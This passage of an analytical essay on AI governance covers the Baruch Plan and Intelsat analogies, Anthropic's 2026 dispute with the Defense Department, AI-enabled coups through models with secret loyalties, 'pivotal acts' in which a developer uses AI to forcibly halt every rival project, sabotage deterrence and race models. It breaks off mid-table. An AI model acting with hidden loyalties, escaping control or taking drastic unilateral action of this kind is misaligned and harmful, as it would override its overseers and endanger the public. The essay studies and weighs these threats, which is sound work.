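In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of American officials and scientists proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. They doubted that inspection alone would work, because the same plant could serve a power station or a weapon, and inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. If the authority alone could run such plants, any plant run by a country would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have similar difficulty judging what a data centre is being used for.

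Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations that June. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

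The two sides could not agree on who should give up an advantage first. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. It would also have lost its veto in an organisation where most members sided with Washington. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks, which did little to build trust. Better terms might still have failed, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme the previous August.

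A country that leads in AI would probably face the same dispute over who acts first. It would want to keep its system until it could verify that others had stopped, and they would not want to stop while it still had the system. AI also makes a handover harder to verify, because a state cannot easily prove that it kept no copy of the weights. Advanced chips can be controlled to some extent, as uranium can, because few companies can make them, but millions are already in private hands. Businesses also use AI every day, so an authority that owned it would control much of the economy.

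The leader's shorter lead in AI could make an agreement easier to reach than it was for nuclear weapons. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the American nuclear monopoly to last as long as 20 years. A leader that is only three months ahead would give up far less by sharing, and its rivals would have less reason to fear that an agreement would leave them permanently behind. But the rivals could also catch up by waiting, so they would have less reason to accept a bad deal.

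### Intelsat and the international laboratory

Intelsat, set up in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites, succeeded on more modest terms. MacAskill and Hadshar of Forethought proposed it as a model for AI in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States was well ahead in satellites and could have built a system alone, but it chose to bring in other countries, which contributed money and gained a share of the service and a vote.

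Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the American company that represented the United States, began with about 61% and also managed the system. Major decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so Comsat could block any of them but needed roughly a third of the other votes to pass one. The partners accepted this partly because the arrangement was temporary. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Intelsat had achieved global coverage by 1969, and it became a private company in 2001.

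The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did little harm because two satellite networks can exist side by side. With transformative AI, a rival project outside the organisation might be the danger the transfer was meant to remove. Intelsat's members had no reason to fear that whoever ran the satellites could overthrow their governments. Intelsat's voting rules are useful to anyone designing an AI body, but its success is little evidence of whether China would join one led by the United States.

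Proposals for an international AI laboratory differ mainly on whether other laboratories may continue. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure laboratory, whose member states would ban all other advanced AI development. This would end the race among members, but it would require the monitoring already discussed and a way to deal with countries that refused to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) includes a milder option, a joint safety research project with access to the companies' models. A developer could support such a project without giving up its system, though the project would have no power to restrain anyone.

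Supporters often call these proposals a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory founded in 1954. CERN's founding treaty bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A laboratory holding dangerous model weights could not adopt the publication rule, and its member countries would have to trust one another's staff to keep its secrets.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

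In 2026 Anthropic tried to set terms for a government's use of its models. Its restrictions were much narrower than those a developer of transformative AI might want, but the conflict still reached two federal courts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do. These facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's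 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations, made under two different laws, arrived on 4 March. That day the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

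Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. The California court issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which went to appeal, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a court brief. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first law, Section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

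The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second law. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the department under Section 4713 of Title 41, which covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

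| Government measure | Legal basis | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Presidential directive | Unlawful retaliation, according to the California court |
| Ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors | Hegseth's directive | Unlawful; the government conceded that he lacked the power |
| Exclusion from national security systems | Section 3252 | Unlawful; a permanent injunction applies |
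| Exclusion from Defense Department contracts | Section 4713 | Lawful, unless the full appeals court disagrees |

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The department has meanwhile carried on without Claude. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other federal agencies may still buy from Anthropic.

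The dispute showed how little control a developer keeps after delivery. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a deployed copy. Its usage policy was only a contract, and it had no technical means to enforce it. It could train a model to refuse some tasks, but the appeals court treated that ability as grounds for excluding the company. Its remaining leverage was the next model, but Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A developer can insist on terms only while its system is clearly better than those available without such terms.

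The government had far more leverage. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that reinstating all the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A smaller company might have given in before any court ruled.

The department also had a reasonable argument. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but should not control lawful military uses of a system on which operations depend. Commanders do need to know that a system will work. But that is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do, and a poor reason to try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

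OpenAI says it obtained limits on similar uses. Its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department objected less to the limits than to their wording, or to the company asking for them. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press in March.

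### The danger of concentrated power

Anthropic worried about two particular uses, but handing over transformative AI raises the larger worry that whoever controls the system could use it to take over the country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI would make it possible for a very small group to do this, even in an established democracy.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even a dictator now depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. If a coup needs the help of 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, someone almost certainly will. If AI systems replace all but ten of them, the chance of exposure falls to about 10%. Leaders could openly build an AI workforce that obeys only them, or someone could give a system a secret loyalty. A few people might also keep the strongest AI abilities in hacking,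 planning and weapons design to themselves.

A national project would worsen that last danger by removing the competing companies whose systems might help others resist. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes a merger, mainly for this reason. It finds the other effects hard to predict. A merger would end the race between Western companies but might intensify the race with China. A single project would be easier for the state to guard but more attractive to spies.

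The danger remains under private control. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt such a coup. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a company has no duty to explain its decisions to people other than its customers and shareholders. Hegseth made a version of this argument when he objected to "unelected tech executives" having a say in military decisions.

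Still, accountability is a reason to prefer a government only if the checks on that government work. In the Anthropic case, a court blocked most of the government's punishment within a month. Nobody could have stopped a company from using its own model unwisely that quickly. But the litigation was unfinished after more than eight months, much longer than a typical lead in 2026, and a faction that already had a decisive system could act long before a final judgment. The case also depended on Anthropic being a separate company that could refuse, publish its reasons and sue. After nationalisation, an employee who objected would have much less protection.

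### Safeguards for a transfer

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. Using several providers would make it harder for one secretly disloyal model to disable an army, and it would leave some companies outside the government's direct control.

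The audits are the weakest of these measures for now, because no test can yet rule out hidden aims in a model. The Defense Department claimed that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. It offered no evidence of any and conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, but it could not have ruled them out by testing. A government receiving transformative AI would worry that the developer had hidden something in it, and citizens would worry that the government had. Until a test for hidden aims exists, auditors will need at least the access that embedded evaluators have.

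Splitting control of the weights can help even without such a test. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of going along with an unlawful order. Giving one official sole control creates a 10% risk of misuse. If running the system requires any three of five officials, and they decide independently, the risk falls to about 0.9%. Requiring all five would make misuse rarer still, but if each also had a 10% chance of being absent or wrongly refusing, they would block a lawful and urgent use 41% of the time. These figures assume independence, and five officials whom the president can dismiss may behave much like one. Control should therefore be split among people in different institutions, such as the legislature, the courts and the developer, or shared with an allied government.

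Limits on use are safer in law than in a contract, because a president can cancel a contract or find a company willing to sign a looser one, whereas a law would bind the government and every supplier. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A developer that wants such limits has to secure them before it hands over the weights. After that, its only leverage is withholding its next model, and it loses that leverage if it is nationalised.

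## Pivotal acts: using AI to stop every other project

A developer that trusts neither its competitors enough for an agreement nor a government enough for a handover could use its system to stop every other AI project by force. No leading AI company has said that it plans to do this, but the argument for it starts from premises that many people in AI safety accept.

### What counts as a pivotal act

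The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he wrote for, defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is strict because people could otherwise stretch the term to cover almost any useful project. Someone studying unemployment among truck drivers might argue that jobs support growth, growth makes countries friendlier, and friendlier countries are less likely to race to build AI. The entry excludes such chains of reasoning, as well as a cure for cancer, which would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

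One of its examples is an AI system that copies 50 researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. One week would give them about 190 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing anyone.

A pivotal act in Arbital's sense therefore doesn't have to harm anyone's property. People usually use the term more narrowly, to mean a single decisive action taken with advanced AI that removes the danger from all other AI projects. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread quickly after 2020, and most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition.

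### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made the case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The argument has five steps:

1. AI chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
2. At least one of them will build a powerful misaligned system, which will kill everyone.
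3. Persuasion will not stop them all. Even if every large developer held back, better chips and algorithms would eventually give smaller ones the same ability.
4. Building only weak, safe systems does not help, because other developers remain free to build strong ones.
5. So a developer that has aligned a powerful system must use it, while few others have one, for a single task large enough to stop the rest.

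His usual example of such a task is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that train and run most AI. He does not recommend it. He thinks the machines that did it would be needlessly hard to align, because they would have to operate safely all over the world. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required, so that researchers can ask whether their alignment method would work on a system that powerful. He also believed that every real candidate was too far outside acceptable opinion to propose, so he used a stand-in to discuss the scale of the problem without defending a particular plan.

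Yudkowsky claims that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment could not stop every other project. People can't stop every dangerous project by themselves, because the people running those projects oppose them and are about as capable. The AI would therefore have to do something its developers could not work out how to do, and a system that capable would be safe only if it were aligned. Developers would have to align it well enough the first time, because they could not practise on a thousand failed attempts. Yudkowsky would accept a system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doubts that anyone is on course to achieve even that.

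This argument leaves out work that people know how to do but cannot do fast enough. Project Glasswing's partners already knew how to look for software flaws, and AI let them find thousands more. But patching software would not stop another company from training a dangerous model, so such work could replace a pivotal act only alongside many other measures.

The act would also have to stop every project. A developer with an independent 95% chance of stopping each of 20 projects would have only a 36% chance of stopping them all. The owners of the stopped projects would then start rebuilding, and the developer's own government would probably try to seize its system. To make the result last, the developer would have to hold off armies and police the world's chip industry for years, which is closer to governing the world than to a single act. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he does not know how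 to solve this political problem, though he considers it easier than alignment.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, replied in two posts in 2022. He argued that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can attempt one. Employees change jobs and talk, so other companies would probably learn of the plan. Those companies would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and some would hurry to build a powerful system first.

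The plan would also cause trouble inside the company. It would have to recruit people willing to break into other companies' systems or destroy their hardware, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. Once the system was ready, staff would feel pressure to act before someone stopped them. In the earlier timing formula, the plan raises h, the danger from competitors, by frightening them, and p, the danger from the developer's own system, by encouraging haste.

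Critch also denies that the danger from other projects means the first developer to align a powerful system must stop them itself. He agrees that misaligned AI could cause human extinction and that someone will probably build it if the world lets every project continue. But he argues that well before the developer aligns such a system, its models will have surprising abilities that it can show to influential people who had doubted the danger, and those people can help bring in regulation.

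Critch also cares who acts. He thinks humanity should have some means of shutting down hardware in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping onto the internet, but he does not want AI developers to plan or build it. An AI system that invades other people's property is dangerous in itself, especially if its developers have misjudged its aims, and competitors have more reason to fear a rival with this power than to fear a public body that answers to them.

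### Pivotal processes

Critch still believes that the world has to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions achieve, step by step, a change as large as a pivotal act. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines hardening on a very large scale, to make the internet far more secure, with a network of devices able to disable equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed the whole system, but a pivotal process if several companies designed the parts and different countries chose to install them.

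He considers the process safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and more practical because the institutions involved would not constantly alarm everyone else. He does not predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan seemed gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused to take part. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any adequate measure would be.

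These are fair questions, and they would need good answers even if the network were very accurate. Suppose it checked 100,000 sites a day and wrongly identified rogue AI in one of every million checks. It would still shut down an innocent site about every ten days, perhaps a hospital's or a foreign army's. But the same questions apply to a pivotal act, and a developer acting alone would give other countries no chance to raise them beforehand. A country asked to install the devices could at least demand safeguards or refuse.

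### Delay and stigma

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to rule out pivotal acts. He expected the first AGI to lead to disaster within a few years unless someone intervened, and he thought careful projects would already be slower than careless ones. He worried that involving many institutions would delay the most careful developer further, and that it might then finish too late or cut back on safety to save time. Weak points could also be harder to spot in a plan with many participants and steps.

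Bensinger distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests. This prevented harm from faulty tests, but he argued that the shortage of testing did far more damage. His distinction matches the one between action risk and inaction risk. A developer that considered only action risk could make the same mistake as the regulators.

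He also objected to vilifying people who discuss pivotal acts. If nobody dared to study the options and an act turned out to be necessary, someone would have to improvise it at the last minute. With open discussion, researchers might find something less destructive than burning GPUs. He suggested running thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and intervene more precisely.

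Critch's objections apply much less to research than to a company's plans. Academics can study whether any pivotal act would work while developers publicly commit to never attempting one. Some suspicion would remain, since a company could read the research and change its mind, but competitors would not have the same reason to rush.

Another commenter thought the developer's original intentions hardly mattered, because an aligned AI would advise its owners for or against a pivotal act. This advice might correct a bad decision if the system was aligned and its owners listened, but it would not undo the fear and haste that the plan had caused in the years before the system existed.

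### The underlying disagreements

Much of the dispute depends on how suddenly AI will improve. Yudkowsky and Bensinger see general intelligence as an invention that has not happened yet. Bensinger points out that people have no separate brain machinery for physics and chemistry, so an AI that learned to do one science well might soon learn the others. The first developer to build such an AI could be far ahead for a short time. If progress is gradual, no developer gets so far ahead, and outsiders have more time to respond to warnings.

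People who expect gradual change also tend to find the idea of a pivotal act misleading. In the discussion of *“Pivotal acts” means something specific*, one critic argued that the idea replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one. He challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

Epoch AI's index rose steadily up to late 2026, which suggests that progress was gradual. A developer that leads by no more than three months probably could not overpower every competitor, let alone every government. This is evidence against a pivotal act being possible soon, but it doesn't rule out a later jump in progress.

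The two sides also disagree about how likely disaster is by default. Let d be the chance of catastrophe if nobody attempts a pivotal act, and a the chance that an attempt itself causes one. If it doesn't, let s be the chance that it permanently stops the other projects, and assume that a failed attempt leaves the original danger unchanged. With an attempt, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

(1 − a) × (1 − (1 − s) × d).

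Suppose, for illustration, that a is 40%, s is 50%, and competitors' fear of the plan may add a 20% chance of catastrophe before the attempt.

| Risk if nobody attempts an act (d) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe without an attempt | With an attempt | With an attempt that competitors feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 54% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 33% | 26% |

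In this example, the attempt is worthwhile only if d is above 57%, or above 68% if the attempt frightens competitors. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain will accept a very dangerous plan that a moderately worried person should reject, even if they agree about everything else. Bensinger dislikes treating a pivotal act as a desperate gamble and compares such an act to the specific key for a specific lock. In terms of the formula, he claims that a well-chosen act would have a lower a and a higher s. Nobody has yet described such an act in enough detail for others to check that claim.

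Institutions also affect d, because effective ones would make disaster less likely without a pivotal act. Yudkowsky challenged Critch to first get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had not banned it even after Covid-19. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the riskiest work, but the order came more than five years after the pandemic began and covered only American money. The response to AI has been similar so far. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to new promises and proposals but no limit on the speed of development.

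Governments have cooperated better on other problems. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But manufacturers could develop affordable substitutes for those chemicals, and more powerful AI has no comparable substitute.

### Force by governments

Karnofsky's plan for Magma also allows for force, but mostly leaves it to governments. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) discusses "drastic measures" for when someone is about to deploy a catastrophic system and nothing milder will stop them. The imaginary agency IAIA would recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI projects, or order governments to do so if it had the authority. Governments could use any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military action. Magma could argue for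 this too, but it would have less influence.

Safe AI might help governments with surveillance or weapons, so Magma could still supply much of the power behind the operation, but officials would decide when to use it. This removes part of Critch's objection, since other companies would not have to fear a competitor attacking them on its own initiative. Foreign states would still have reason to fear an attack, and a government with such tools could turn them against its own citizens.

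Karnofsky warns that the request could backfire, because a government that heard how dangerous a foreign system was might rush to deploy its own first. He therefore wants the people who approach officials to already have strong relationships with them. Preparation could also include standing legal authority to act on IAIA's recommendations, and chips that others can monitor or switch off.

As a last resort, he can imagine Magma and IAIA supporting the deployment of a system with a real risk of catastrophic misalignment, if others would otherwise deploy something worse. He sets a high bar for this because developers tend to be biased in their own favour.

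In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different role for states. They expect states to deter one another from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would have reason to carry out the threat because a rival's system might escape control or give the rival a decisive advantage. It would start with covert sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks, and use physical attacks only as a last resort.

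Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual sabotage slows both sides, unlike a race, which speeds them up. But they warn that projects may become very hard to hack or sabotage by other means. Deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Strong security keeps foreign agencies from stealing a cautious developer's weights, but it also keeps them from disabling its system, which could make a rival state more likely to consider a physical attack. The developer's caution would protect it only if the rival could confirm that its work was safe, perhaps through inspections.

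Deterrence also requires each side to recognise when the other has gone too far. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state must notice a dangerous project before it succeeds. It could easily miss a hidden advance or mistake ordinary research for a bid for superintelligence.

Past sabotage has mostly delayed projects rather than ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which many experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into a secret nuclear weapons programme. A delay of a few months could still be valuable in AI, where leads are short, but repeated attacks might lead developers to do the most dangerous work in secret.

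### MIRI's turn to an international halt

Yudkowsky and MIRI now mainly want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In early 2024 MIRI said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

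Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made their case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Later that year, tens of thousands of people signed a separate statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

MIRI's governance researchers want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, which they call an "off switch", and then to agree on a halt. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, while leaving existing safe uses of AI available. It relies on the same kinds of verification as a joint slowdown would, but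 applies them much more widely.

The halt fits Yudkowsky's original argument better than it may seem, because *AGI Ruin* made an exception for a complete worldwide stop to progress in both chips and algorithms. A cap on computing power alone would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a given model fell to a third each year, then after five years the largest permitted training run could produce a model that had once required 243 times as much. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to monitor than chips because a few people can do it with little equipment.

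A halt also does not require an aligned superintelligence, the part of a pivotal act that Yudkowsky considers furthest out of reach, but it needs the political cooperation that he told Critch not to count on. He is explicit that a country that refuses should face airstrikes on its data centres. Such a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war, so the threat is much less credible against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

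A cautious developer that supports a halt is arguing for a law that would end its own most advanced work. It could offer to stop once the same law binds its competitors, and it could open its data centres to inspectors before the law exists. Unlike preparations for a pivotal act, these steps would give its competitors less reason to hurry.

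## Models of whether a cautious developer can stay in front

A developer that delays a release or moves staff to safety research risks letting competitors overtake it. Game theorists can model this risk by specifying what each developer wants and can do, then looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The models below are too simple to predict what a particular company will do, but they help show when developers can stay cautious despite competition.

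### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. According to the EA Forum's *AI race*, the model fits any technology that mostly benefits its first developer and that teams can develop faster by taking fewer precautions.

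Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. In equilibrium the winner's safety is

s = Δ / e,

up to the maximum of 1. The runner-up will cut its safety as long as it would rather win with a riskier AI than let the leader win with a safer one, and the leader has to cut its own safety enough to stay in front. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader's safety would double to 0.6. A leader in this model can be only as careful as its lead and its rivals' attitudes allow.

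Adding teams usually shrinks the lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity, the chance of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

The danger is lower if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of 1/n, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Ignorance helps because a team can't tell whether cutting its safety a little will change the result, whereas a runner-up that knows the size of the gap knows exactly how much to cut. The effect is larger when skill matters more than risk-taking. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, five ignorant teams take full precautions, but five informed teams have a 39% chance of causing a disaster.

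*Racing to the precipice* describes this effect of information as surprising, and it seems to count against the transparency that many safety proposals recommend. But each team in the model makes only one decision, so no team can see a rival cutting its precautions and respond. Information therefore helps a team win without helping the group enforce restraint.

### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at any time. A safety threshold, much like the top of Carlsmith's safety range, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where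 α is larger than β.

In the simplest case, the hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold. If two level firms race, their profits grow by α − β a year until a disaster happens. If they both pace, by moving along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow by only g(α − β) a year, but they face no hazard. Pacing is at least as profitable as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, the firms should prefer pacing once the hazard reaches 5% a year.

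This is also the lowest hazard at which permanent pacing from a level start can be an equilibrium. Below it, either firm could do better by breaking away, because a firm that races is sure of at least the profit it would make if both raced. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own extra growth while its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the higher cutoff is 15% a year.

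| Hazard above the threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Yes | No |
| 5% to 15% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 15% a year | No | Yes |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing as profitable as it is under the rising one.

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A credible public commitment could therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's profits. Below the lower cutoff, a promise to pace would be worth little, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

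### What the leader does when the follower races

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy does not keep the leader in front. Under this strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may slow down or pause to let it, because the two firms will then pace together. If the follower uses the racing strategy instead, it keeps racing after it catches up, so the leader gains only a short period of safety and loses its lead. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down against a racing follower earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start.

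The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Above the higher cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never stops racing. The slowdown is temporary, because the rival will eventually overtake the leader and push the frontier above the threshold.

The firms can also wait too long to slow down. If the frontier is far above the threshold, level firms race even under the pacing strategy, because they would give up too much during a pause long enough for safety to catch up. With a hazard of 10% a year, a discount rate of 15%, and the other numbers as before, the firms will pause only if the frontier is no more than about 1.6 years of full-speed development above the threshold. At that distance, the pause would already last more than three years.

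Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%. Faster profit growth makes pacing harder to sustain. If α and β were both ten times as high, the hazard would also have to be ten times as high to produce the same restraint, so a commercial boom could keep firms racing despite a very serious risk.

### Why hidden models undermine pacing

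If a rival sees a firm's internal model only after a delay of L years, the firm can race in secret and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival responds. Pacing is not an equilibrium below the lower cutoff, even if the delay is very short. Between the two cutoffs, it is an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough, and above the higher cutoff it can be an equilibrium with any delay.

With the same illustrative profit and discount rates, the longest tolerable delay is zero at a hazard of 5% a year, about one year at 6%, and nearly six years at 10%. The last two limits are generous, but they depend on slow growth in profits. If every yearly rate in the example were ten times as high, the one-year limit would fall to about five weeks and the six-year limit to about seven months. A developer could easily reach the five-week limit by keeping a model internal.

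Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by revealing internal progress before a product launch. Information helps here because a firm that can observe a rival's speed can respond before the rival gains much from cheating. It hurts in the one-move race because knowing a rival's position helps a team judge how much safety to sacrifice. Evaluators might provide more of the useful information and less of the harmful kind if they confirmed whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how close the competitors were.

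### How much the prize for being first matters

Gan estimates how much faster companies develop AI because they compete. In his main example, three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research throughout a takeoff period. This period runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any company ruins all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

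A company will delay another month if doing so reduces cumulative hazard enough. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, the required reduction is 0.0025. For a racing company it is 0.083, about 33 times as much. A racing company counts only a third of the industry hazard that its own work adds, which triples the requirement to 0.0075, and the contest for the prize adds another 0.075.

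| Conditions | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
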